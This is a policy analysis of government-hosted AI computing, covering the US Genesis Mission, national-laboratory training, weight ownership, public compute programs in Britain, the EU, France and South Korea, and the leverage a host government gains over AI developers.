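The order directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, secure cloud computing and federal scientific data into one platform. Researchers would use it to train "scientific foundation models", which are large models for fields such as biology or materials science, and to build AI agents that run experiments. The platform must support large-scale training, but the order doesn't mention building a general-purpose model to compete with those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

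Once the department has vetted them, companies can get access to the platform's data, models and computers through partnership agreements. The government gets help from companies that have better AI and more computing than it does. Trump left it to the department to decide who would own, license and sell the results. He did not claim access to the companies' own models, whereas Biden did in his lease terms.

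By July 2026 the Genesis Mission's consortium had more than 340 members, including 157 companies (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The government had announced its first 278 projects and more than $5 billion in federal commitments. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects on subjects including fusion energy and nuclear fuel (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). Microsoft pledged $60 million, mostly in credits for researchers to use its cloud and AI services.

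Genesis therefore gives the government experience working with AI companies at its laboratories, but it is much too small to pay for frontier training. The $5 billion is less than a sixth of the estimated cost of the Abilene campus. Money is already causing some tension, and Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

### Proposals for a national project

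Some people want the government to go much further. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the security argument, claiming that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company and that the stakes are too high to leave things as they are.

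Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, that the national security agencies would become heavily involved around 2026 or 2027. Their involvement has grown, but so far the government has mostly leased out land, bought access to models and offered security advice, and has not taken over frontier training.

The GOCO model is an obvious way to carry out these proposals, though they don't depend on it. Congress would pay for a campus, and the government would own the buildings and chips. The operator could be an existing laboratory contractor or a company set up by one or more frontier developers. Researchers would get security clearances and bring their methods, and the government could license the finished model back to the companies.

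### How large could such a project be?

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations by the end of 2027. The run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training and come roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

Berg and Ho based their budget for an AI project on earlier US projects. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA received 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo program, which would be $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed that an AI project would get the Apollo amount each year for three years and spend 80% of it on hardware. They also assumed that chips would deliver 30% more computing per dollar each year, and that a 100-day training run would use 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. Under these assumptions,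 the run would perform 1.2 × 10^29 calculations.

For their other estimate, Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's revenue and assumed that most of the country's AI chips went to a single project. The project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and could perform about 3 × 10^29 calculations in 100 days. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts. They thought the government could supply this from gas plants already planned for 2027, using the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first.

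The estimate describes what is physically possible and is not a prediction that it would happen. It assumes ample money and political support, with the caveat that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. A thousandfold increase in compute would also require a series of smaller test runs, which take time regardless of funding.

Private companies have since caught up with the spending in this scenario. *'Now, compute is revenue'* (Kelly, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue had grown 117% in a year. Revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was about $41 billion, so sales were now running at more than $350 billion a year. If three-quarters of that hardware goes to the United States, buyers there are spending about $270 billion a year on it, more than the whole Apollo-sized budget.

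The government could therefore no longer get far ahead just by spending at Apollo-program levels. It would have to pool chips that private companies already own or have ordered. Berg and Ho expected pooling alone to bring progress in compute forward by about a year.

The power comparison has also changed. When Epoch AI published *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the largest AI supercomputer it knew of drew about 300 megawatts. New Carlisle now has more than three times that. If the record for power keeps doubling every ten months, a private campus will reach the size of Berg and Ho's project in early 2029, a little over a year after their date. That estimate may be too early, since campuses this large take years to build and OpenAI's 8-gigawatt site in Ohio isn't due to be finished until 2032.

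### The case for using a laboratory

The best argument for training frontier models in these facilities is that staff at some of them already know how to keep secrets. Los Alamos staff, for example, are used to clearances, guards and isolated networks, which many AI researchers have never worked with. The government could also more easily share intelligence about foreign spies with people it has already cleared.

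However, a GOCO machine isn't necessarily very secure. Lux follows rules called "DOE Moderate", which allow export-controlled data but are probably less strict than FedRAMP High, the standard RAND expected at SL4. Mission will be much better protected because it will run only classified work, but a frontier training run would compete for time with its main job, simulations for the nuclear weapons program.

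A laboratory is also more accountable to the public than a private developer. Federal officials work on site, the department's inspector general can investigate, and Congress controls the budget. But outsiders would see much less of a classified project, so the public would depend on a few officials and members of Congress to notice problems.

Public ownership would let taxpayers benefit directly from a model they had paid for. The government could license it to many companies, give researchers access or keep it for defense. But public ownership would also give the government a great deal of power over the technology, especially if there were only one such project.

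### The case against

**Speed.** Los Alamos announced its Mission supercomputer in October 2025 and may not have all of it until 2028, partly because the laboratory works with chip designers to suit the machine to its own simulations. By contrast, xAI built its 140-megawatt data center in 122 days. The Department of Energy can move faster when a company shares the cost, as it did with Lux, which took about 13 months from announcement to operation. But Lux has less than 1% of the chips that the data center in Abilene could hold.

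Laboratory staff work for a contractor, so they aren't tied to the civil service pay scale. But the department still oversees what the contractor pays them, and a laboratory has no shares to offer. Frontier developers pay some researchers millions of dollars a year, much of it in shares. Some people would accept less for work they thought important to the country, but probably too few to staff several competing projects.

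A model trained on public data would not normally be classified. If its training data included nuclear weapons secrets, the weights would almost certainly have to be classified, because nobody can find and remove the secret information in a trillion numbers. Even a model trained only on public data would be hard to move off a classified network, since officials would need to be confident that nothing secret had come with it.

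A developer wants to release its model commercially to millions of people soon after finishing it, but a laboratory has to review what it publishes. Even Los Alamos's news releases about Mission carry a document release number. Federal rules also generally bar laboratories like Los Alamos from using their special access to government facilities to compete with private companies, so a public chatbot from Los Alamos would be an odd fit.

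A campus like Abilene would cost $32 billion, more than half of the Energy Department's annual budget of about $50 billion, and its chips would need replacing within a few years. Congress would also have to keep funding it. Los Alamos described even its Mission and Vision supercomputers as dependent on future appropriations.

For these reasons, a laboratory seems better suited to training a model for the government's own secret work than one that a company wants to sell. The government could also adapt a finished commercial model on machines it already has.

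### Who would own the weights?

The answer depends on the type of agreement covering the training. The standard terms predate today's AI models and don't mention weights, so the table gives the likely result rather than settled law.

| | The laboratory trains the model itself | The laboratory and a developer do joint research | A developer pays for private use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the weights? | Probably the government | Whoever the agreement names; the government usually keeps a license to inventions | Probably the developer |
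| Who can publish them? | The laboratory, if the department allows it | Either side, within the agreement and after a review | The developer, subject to export rules |
| Who can stop the run? | The contracting officer or the laboratory | The laboratory; the developer can withdraw its staff and support | The developer or the laboratory |

If the laboratory trains the model under its operating contract, the weights probably count as data or software first produced under that contract, which would make them government property. Triad could ask for permission to license them, but it could not simply release them, or keep them if it lost the contract.

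Joint research usually takes place under a cooperative research and development agreement, one of the options Trump listed for Genesis. The laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay the company. The two sides can keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years, which is longer than most frontier models stay competitive.

Paying for private use is the best option for a developer that wants to keep its model. Developers can already do this on Lux, for projects lasting six months to five years. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours, enough for about 10^25 calculations, or half the compute used to train GPT-4. The developer would generally keep its data, but the laboratory would run the machine and could interrupt a job for security or maintenance.

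The hardest case is a developer that brings in its own model and lets the laboratory train it further. The company would still own the original weights, but the new weights would combine its work with the laboratory's, and both could reasonably claim them. They should settle ownership in writing before training starts, along with who may copy the weights and who must delete them afterward.

The developer should also ask for the right to stop the training run. On a classified network, its engineers could work only while the government allowed them access, and the laboratory could keep training without them.

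## What land and supercomputers do other governments offer AI developers?

Britain, the European Union and South Korea mainly offer AI developers time on partly publicly funded computers. Britain and France also offer sites for private data centers. These governments want to give researchers and small firms computing they could not otherwise afford, and to depend less on foreign suppliers. The EU comes closest to promising secure hosting for advanced models, but its rules are meant more to limit the reach of foreign courts and owners than to stop foreign spies.

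### Britain's shared supercomputer

Isambard-AI is the most powerful public computer in Britain. The government paid for it, and the University of Bristol runs it. It cost £225 million, according to insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025). That is about 1% of the estimated cost of OpenAI's Abilene campus. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each combining an ordinary processor with a GPU about as fast as an H100.

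Academics and companies have been able to apply for time on the supercomputer since its launch in July 2025. Start-ups can also apply through the government's Sovereign AI fund, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The government decides who gets time. TechInformed reported that the first open call ran for only a few weeks but drew enough demand to fill the machine for a year.

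Most users get a small share of the machine's time. In 2025 the standard route offered up to 10,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), and small firms registered in the UK could get up to 20,000, according to SETsquared (2025). A larger call in 2026 offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours to researchers and AI developers based in the UK, according to ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*. The largest award is about 3% of what the machine can supply in a year.

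### The Growth Zone at Culham

AI Growth Zones are areas where the British government wants companies to build data centers quickly. The government chose Culham, a fusion research campus near Oxford, as the first zone. UKTN (2025) reported that normal planning rules will not apply in the zones.

Culham has spare power because a large fusion experiment there has closed. In a 2024 notice, the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the government agency based on the campus, advertised 575 megawatts of peak capacity and 144 megawatts of steady supply. Data centers run around the clock, so they depend on the steady supply, which at Culham is about a sixth of what Abilene has for computing.

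UKAEA also described Culham as a "secure/patrolled closed site". That makes it probably the nearest British equivalent to Savannah River.

The commercial data center has been slow to appear. UKAEA was already looking for a partner to design it by February 2025, and later published a notice inviting data center hosts, cloud companies and investors to come forward. UKAEA also wanted a long-term investor to develop the wider campus. It is unclear whether either search has succeeded.

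So far, the government has paid for Sunrise, a £45 million supercomputer for fusion research. It uses 1.4 megawatts, about 1% of the site's steady supply. UKAEA's *£45 million for UK's first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy* gave a target opening date of June 2026, but Culham Campus later said October. Both call it a first step toward the Growth Zone, but it is of little use to a frontier developer because it is meant for fusion scientists.

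### The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

An "AI factory" is a public supercomputer with a support service for local users. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which pools money from the EU and participating countries, is setting up 19 of them. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) promises small firms and start-ups free support there. EuroHPC buys some of the machines itself, including the one in the Netherlands, which it will own according to its tender notice. The most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has the computing power of about 24,000 H100 chips.

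EU officials thought these machines could train only mid-sized models, so they planned a larger type of site, the gigafactory. Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) supplied the legal basis in January 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out two sizes:

| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum at opening | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
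| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money at opening, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money for expansion, per site | €400 million | €800 million |

EuroHPC counts each of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips as 7.26 H100s, so a consortium could reach a count of 100,000 with only about 13,800 Vera Rubin chips, in 192 racks.

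Unlike the US Energy Department, EuroHPC isn't offering land. Each consortium has to find its own site, although a public body may contribute land if the EU's limits on state aid allow it. The consortium also builds and runs the gigafactory, which EuroHPC estimates will cost €4–5 billion or more. The EU and the participating countries pay by buying computing time for five years after the site opens. The EU will spend no more than 17% of what the consortium invests in computing equipment, and the countries must at least match the EU's contribution.

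### Who gets time on a gigafactory

The public's share of a large site's computing time could be quite small. Suppose an hour on one H100-equivalent costs €2, an invented price. The €400 million that the EU and its partners would initially spend at the site would then buy 200 million hours. Spread over five years, that equals about 4,600 chips running nonstop, which is fewer than Isambard-AI has and 11% of the minimum number the site must have at opening.

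EuroHPC wants this computing time to go to researchers, public authorities and companies, with particular attention to start-ups and small firms. Initially, about 40% of the time at the large sites and about half at the medium sites would go to ready-made AI services, such as access to finished models. The rest would go to people who develop or adapt models. If a public user needs many chips at once to train a large model, the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide them.

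The operator can sell everything else commercially, including to customers outside Europe. It must screen all users, and a public oversight body has to approve access for any non-European customer that might raise security concerns.

### Delays in Europe

Governments and companies were eager at first. An early, informal round drew 76 proposals from 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. The article expected the formal call by the end of 2025, but the European Commission later planned it for the first quarter of 2026. In April, *EU's AI 'gigafactories' project plagued by tech and budgetary bottlenecks* (Bertuzzi and Crofts, 2026) reported that tight budgets and limited access to advanced technology were delaying the call. EuroHPC opened it on July 30.

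In October the EU moved the deadline for bids from November 12 to December 3 after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders for large public contracts often wait until the last few days, so the lack of bids by October is not strong evidence of a failure.

The next delay came on November 5, when EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the medium sites to February 4, 2027, so that countries could finish their budget procedures and commit funds. The deadline for the large sites stayed at December 3. Agence Europe lists Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain as the countries taking part in the large-site group.

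At least one serious bid for an AI gigafactory is on the way. Stan (2026) reported in November, in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, that Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. At least one of those sites would have to reach 75,000 H100-equivalents by itself.

The winners will have up to 18 months to open after signing their contracts, so the first gigafactories will probably start operating in the second half of 2028. Their expansion is less certain. The EU has committed about €1 billion, but up to €4 billion more depends on a budget for 2028 onward that it has not yet adopted.

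### France's ready sites

France's offer looks more like the American one because it consists of places to build. In February 2025, when Paris hosted an international AI summit, the French government presented 35 sites it considered ready for data centers. The state-owned power company EDF also offered four of its own sites, with grid connections totaling about 2 gigawatts, nearly twice the power New Carlisle uses for computing.

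The French state acts mainly as a broker, helping investors find land and electricity. A private company that builds on one of these sites owns its machines and chooses its customers, so the offer does not by itself reserve any computing for French researchers. The offer also does not include guards. It is still unclear how many of the 35 sites will get a large AI data center.

France is also getting a public supercomputer, Alice Recoque. It will be Europe's second exascale machine, meaning it can do at least a billion billion precise calculations per second. EuroHPC JU expects it in 2027 (*EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026).

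### South Korea's national center

South Korea wants its National AI Computing Center to supply companies, universities and research organizations with chips for training very large models. A public-private joint venture, led by a consortium headed by Samsung SDS, will build and run it at Haenam in the country's southwest.

South Korea's first two tenders for its National AI Computing Center failed, and only the Samsung SDS consortium bid in the third, in October 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium to Build "National AI Computing Center" in Haenam*. The government confirmed the choice in May 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project* puts the cost at 2.5 trillion won, or roughly $1.9 billion. The money is both public and private, and state-owned banks have examined whether to provide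 loans and buy shares.

Construction of South Korea's national AI computing center began on August 3, 2026, and should finish by 2028. The center will open partially in 2027 with computing that Samsung SDS already owns, according to MLex's *Construction begins on South Korea's national AI computing center* (2026). The government had announced 15,000 GPUs by 2028, but at the groundbreaking officials called that number a target and said they had not chosen the chips, Money Today (2026) reported. By EuroHPC's index, 15,000 of the Nvidia B200s in the original plan would equal 48,000 H100s, while 15,000 Rubin chips would equal about 109,000.

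Besides this site, the South Korean government is spending about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 GPUs and placing them with three Korean cloud companies, according to the OECD's entry for the *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). One aim is to reduce reliance on computing abroad. *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* (Han, 2026) reported that officials also want to develop Korean AI chips alongside the foreign ones and make the country an Asian hub.

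### The programs compared

| Program | Size | Public money | Who owns or runs the machines | Who may use them | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 GPUs | £225 million | University of Bristol runs it | UK-based researchers and firms | Running |
| Culham | 144 MW of steady power, of which Sunrise uses 1.4 MW | £45 million for Sunrise | A commercial data center would need a private partner | Sunrise is for fusion research | Sunrise due in October; no known partner for the data center |
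| EU AI factories | Up to about 24,000 H100-equivalents (JUPITER) | EU and national funds | EuroHPC owns some of them | Researchers, public bodies and firms in participating countries | 19 selected, some running |
| EU gigafactories | At least 75,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents after expansion | €1 billion from the EU, at least matched by countries; possibly €4 billion more from the EU | Winning consortia | Public-interest users for the public share, screened customers for the rest | Bids due in December and February |
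| French sites | 35 sites | None reserved for computing | Private companies | The owner decides | Number of sites in use unclear |
| South Korea's center | 15,000 GPUs as a target | Part of 2.5 trillion won | Public-private joint venture | Companies, universities and research organizations | Under construction |

### Protection from courts, not from spies

EuroHPC says that gigafactories should protect AI models. In its tender, it argues that companies will bring their most sensitive work only if they are certain their data and models will stay under their own control and outside other countries' jurisdiction. It also expects the sites to handle "large-scale frontier AI training".

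EuroHPC's detailed rules focus on foreign control. The company that leads each consortium must be under European control. Qualified staff must run critical systems from inside the EU, and operational data must stay there. A public body must approve any major change of ownership. These rules would help if, say, an American court ordered a data center operator to hand over a customer's files. They would help less against a foreign intelligence service, which would not go through a court.

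The rules against theft are much vaguer. Bidders need good cybersecurity and physical security, and sites that do sensitive work, such as defense research, must strengthen both and comply with NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law. The security section of the tender doesn't specify what kind of attacker a site must withstand, and sites don't have to be able to hold classified data. Security and customer support together make up only 6% of the quality score used to choose the winners, while financial feasibility makes up 40%.

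These rules don't require a site to reach RAND's SL4 or SL5. A gigafactory operator could build much stronger security than they require, and EuroHPC gives credit for extra isolation for sensitive work. Britain's computing program has a different purpose and gives hundreds of outside users access to a university machine, which is far from an isolated enclave for model weights.

Even the protection from foreign law has a large gap. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that global cloud companies can become a gigafactory's main customers, and that the services they sell from it may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. The EU probably needs such customers to fill the sites. But a European firm that rented a gigafactory's chips through an American cloud company could again be exposed to the foreign law it was trying to avoid. The screening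 of users would still apply.

### Are the machines too small?

Critics usually say these programs are too small and too late to compete with American companies. As one check, the table shows how long each machine would need for a training run of 10^26 calculations, roughly what a recent frontier model took. The estimates assume that the machine does nothing else and runs at 40% of its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

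| Machine | H100-equivalents | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | About 5,400 | 9 months |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 2 months |
| South Korea's center, with B200s | 48,000 | 1 month |
| Large gigafactory at its minimum size after expansion | 100,000 | 2 weeks |

A large gigafactory could train a model of that size, and even JUPITER could if everyone else stopped using it. The main problem is having to share the machine. The biggest award in Isambard-AI's 2026 call would cover about 4% of such a training run, and a frontier developer would also need the machine every day for its experiments.

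Even after expansion, all seven gigafactories at their minimum power would together have 930 megawatts, less than the private campus at New Carlisle has today. They would reach that size in 2029 at the earliest, if the money comes through, and by then frontier data centers will be larger. Bidders may build more than the minimum, and EuroHPC gives extra points for up to 200,000 H100-equivalents at a large site, but it offers no extra money for the additional capacity. Private buyers are also well ahead in South Korea, where about 50,000 of the more than 260,000 GPUs that NVIDIA (2025) announced were for the government's program.

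Defenders can reply that most of these machines were never meant to compete with OpenAI. This is convincing for Isambard-AI, where a few hundred thousand GPU-hours can make a research project possible and demand far exceeds supply. It is also convincing for most AI factories.

It is harder to argue that owning machines makes a country independent. A country with its own machines can keep its hospitals, ministries and laboratories running if a foreign cloud company cuts them off, and it doesn't need a frontier-sized campus to do that. But the chips in these machines are mostly American. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) makes the same point about the EU's plan. According to CDE Almería, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. EuroHPC wants European software in place within four years of opening, but it only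 encourages bidders to use European chips. An American export ban would leave the existing machines running but could stop Europe from replacing or expanding them.

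## What control does a government gain over a developer whose computing it hosts?

A host government has the most control before it signs a lease, while it can still pick another tenant. After that, an ordinary ground lease lets it block a sale or refuse a renewal but gives it little control over how the developer uses the chips. It would gain much more control if it also supplied the electricity, as the US government plans to do in Ohio, or if it owned the building. But in 2026 the US government showed that it can seriously harm a developer without hosting any of its computing.

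### What each power rests on

A contract gives the government only the powers that the developer or its landlord agreed to. A statute can apply to a developer anywhere in the country, but a court may find that an agency has applied it too broadly. A government that physically holds the computers can use that control immediately, whatever a court later decides.

| Power | What it rests on | In Ohio |
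|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tenant | Broad discretion under the leasing statutes | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly helped decide who would get the electricity |
| Supplying electricity | Contract, and possession if the state owns the power plant | Would matter for most of the campus after the first phase |
| Renewing or ending the lease | Contract, within limits set by statute | Applies only to buildings on federal land |
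| Approving sales and subletting | Contract | Applies only to federal land; the terms are not public |
| Entering the site | Contract for a landlord's visits; possession if the state guards the gate | Applies only to federal land; the terms are not public |
| Demanding access to models | Contract, or possession if the state holds a copy; no clear statute | No known term |

A government's threat not to renew a lease is weak at first, because the lease has decades left to run and the developer will have replaced its chips several times before it ends. The threat is stronger when the first term is short, as the Department of Energy plans at Paducah.

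The power to approve sales can matter much sooner. A developer or its landlord may need a new investor quickly, and a government that takes six months to answer could ruin the deal without refusing it. It could also ask for concessions in return for a fast answer, such as better security or cheap computing time.

At a guarded site, the host's power to keep people out matters more than its right as landlord to enter. A host that issues the entry badges could turn away a developer's foreign engineers, and the developer might have to stop work while it disputed the decision.

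A government's access to a developer's models depends almost entirely on the agreements the developer signs, because no statute clearly entitles an agency to a private company's model weights. Biden's revoked order would have put an access term into leases. If the weights are already on government-owned machines, the government may be able to access them without the developer's permission, unless the developer has encrypted them and kept the keys.

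### Who gets the electricity in Ohio?

On July 26, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US government controlled the electricity for the Ohio campus and that Lutnick was helping decide which company would receive it. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been in advanced talks for several weeks, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had each recently approached Lutnick about the site. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had the lease.

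Neither Smith nor Quartz (2026), which also summarized the Journal's report, mentions published criteria or a formal competition. So it is hard to tell what Lutnick considered, or how much the government's view counted compared with that of SB Energy, the landlord. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer) describes the rent, the financing and $80 million for community projects, but mentions no promise by OpenAI to share models with the government. The government hasn't publicly said that it asked for such a promise.

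The government's electricity also doesn't exist yet. It is supposed to come from 9.2 gigawatts of new gas plants, which Smith wrote that SB Energy would operate for a government fee. But Latitude Media (2026) reported in September that SB Energy said in the filing for its stock offering that it expects neither to own nor to operate the plants, which a separate SoftBank affiliate is developing. The filing is probably the better evidence.

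*Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from the filing that the Commerce Department and an entity belonging to Japan's state-owned lender would jointly own the plants. But SB Energy says it has no agreement, binding or not, with any government body on funding, building, owning or running them. An amendment on November 19 removed the statement that the plants were not yet "contracted", which may mean that someone has signed a contract, but the plants remain unfinanced and unbuilt.

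Japan would probably have a say too. The two governments would share the proceeds from selling electricity until Japan had recovered its investment, and the American share would then rise to 90%. If the US government withheld electricity to pressure a customer, the plants would earn less, so Japan would have a strong reason to object.

OpenAI expects to run the first 800 megawatts mainly on electricity from the existing grid, so the government would gain little control over that phase through its gas plants. It could gain more over the other 7.2 gigawatts, because most of the later buildings may have to wait for those plants. Latitude Media considers it unlikely that PJM, the regional grid operator, could supply the whole campus.

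The government would have the most influence over those buildings before anyone signs a long-term contract for their electricity, because withholding the electricity after that would be a breach. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes Nvidia's guarantee as covering both lease and power payments to SB Energy, so OpenAI will probably buy its electricity through that company. OpenAI's leases let it terminate if SB Energy misses certain milestones. If Washington delayed the electricity for long enough, OpenAI might be able to leave, and SB Energy would be left with the empty buildings.

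### Illustration: what 800 idle megawatts would cost

Suppose a developer has just filled 800 megawatts of buildings with chips, and these buildings, unlike those in OpenAI's first phase, depend entirely on government electricity. The government then refuses to turn on the power until the developer agrees to a new demand.

Smith's figures put the cost of the Ohio campus at more than $500 billion for about 10 gigawatts, or roughly $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 800 megawatts of capacity costs $40 billion. If the investment loses its value evenly over five years, leaving it idle costs about $22 million a day, or $8 billion a year. That estimate is slightly too high, because buildings last much longer than chips. If chips make up 70% of the cost and everything else lasts 20 years, the loss is about $17 million a day.

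The developer could instead move its chips elsewhere. The table still uses the simpler five-year write-off and the 70% share for chips, which is $28 billion. A developer that owns the building loses the other $12 billion when it leaves, while a tenant that can end its lease leaves that loss to the landlord. The table excludes the cost of moving the chips.

| Where the chips could go | Time idle | Cost to a developer that owns the building | Cost to a tenant that can end its lease |
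|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere yet; someone must build a new site | 2 years | $23 billion | $11 billion |
| A site with electricity that becomes free in six months | 6 months | $15 billion | $3 billion |
| An empty building with electricity | 1 month | $12.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

Suppose the government wants a free copy of the developer's best model, and the developer would accept a loss of up to $5 billion to avoid handing it over. If the developer had nowhere else to go, leaving would cost it $11 billion, so it would probably agree unless it expected the government to back down soon. It could refuse if it had an empty building elsewhere, because leaving would then cost only $0.5 billion.

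A developer with other sites can also leave its chips in place and run its most urgent work elsewhere during the dispute. OpenAI plans to spend around $750 billion on computing through 2030, including $20 billion on its own data center in Georgia, according to Quartz. A $40 billion phase would be about 5% of that total. But Nvidia could sell OpenAI 16 gigawatts of computing by 2030, according to Rooprai and Bautzer, and the full Ohio campus would equal half of that. Washington's influence over OpenAI could therefore grow a lot as the campus fills up.

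The government's control would rise and fall with each generation of chips. A developer has the most to lose just after it installs new chips. Five years later those chips are worth little, and the developer can put the next ones somewhere else. If OpenAI upgrades the Ohio site repeatedly, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects, the government's control would rise again with each upgrade.

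### Powers that don't depend on hosting

The US government used two other powers against Anthropic in 2026, and neither depended on where the company's computers were.

**Export controls.** On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no way to check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The models came back on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

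The Commerce Department told a company in a confidential letter that it now needs a license to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. One rule that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident. It is also unclear whether answering a question over the internet exports anything, because the user never receives the model's weights. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover. Commerce could reply that people can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers.

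Experts disagree about how strong the government's position was. Rozenshtein considered its authority plausible. A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23, but Anthropic had already complied. The order worked for almost three weeks despite these doubts.

Its influence also went beyond Anthropic. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat to other developers. Trump's June 2 order does not authorize mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a licensing system with no basis in statute. But a company may cooperate before it receives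 a letter because it fears getting one.

Critics disagree about whether Commerce had a good reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary, saying it apparently followed Amazon's report of a way around the models' safeguards, with no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The Center for American Progress accepts that Mythos's hacking abilities may have made restricting it legitimate, but mainly objects that the president could use the same secret process to favor friends or punish enemies.

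**The supply-chain designation.** The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In letters dated March 3, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this label before. The designation affects what the government and its contractors may buy, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from training models or selling them to other customers.

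The courts have split, partly because there are two designations. The Pentagon issued them under separate statutes, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic challenged one in a federal court in California and the other in the appeals court in Washington, D.C. A 2018 supply-chain law lets companies take such cases directly to that appeals court, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

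| Date in 2026 | California court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Temporarily blocked the designation | |
| April 8 | | Refused to pause the designation, while expecting "some irreparable harm" to Anthropic |
| August | Ruled largely for Anthropic on free-speech grounds | |
| September 25 | | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported the April decision, and Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported the August one. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Anthropic's side argued that a government that dislikes a model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority instead accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models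 was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

### What hosting would add

An ordinary ground lease adds little to these powers. Commerce's letter made two models unavailable worldwide in a day. Ending a lease would take away one site, probably after months of notice, and the developer could keep serving the same models from elsewhere.

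Hosting could give a government more control over training. The supply-chain designation did not restrict training, and the export order would have allowed Anthropic's American staff to keep working on the models. A host that supplied the electricity could completely stop a training run on its site, before the developer had a finished model to restrict.

A government could also use a lease to get lasting commitments that no statute clearly lets it impose, such as security standards or regular evaluations. A developer that had agreed to the terms would have little ground to complain that the agency had exceeded its authority. This seems to be the most useful thing hosting adds for a government that wants to supervise AI development openly. But such terms, like Biden's, would bind only developers who want the site.

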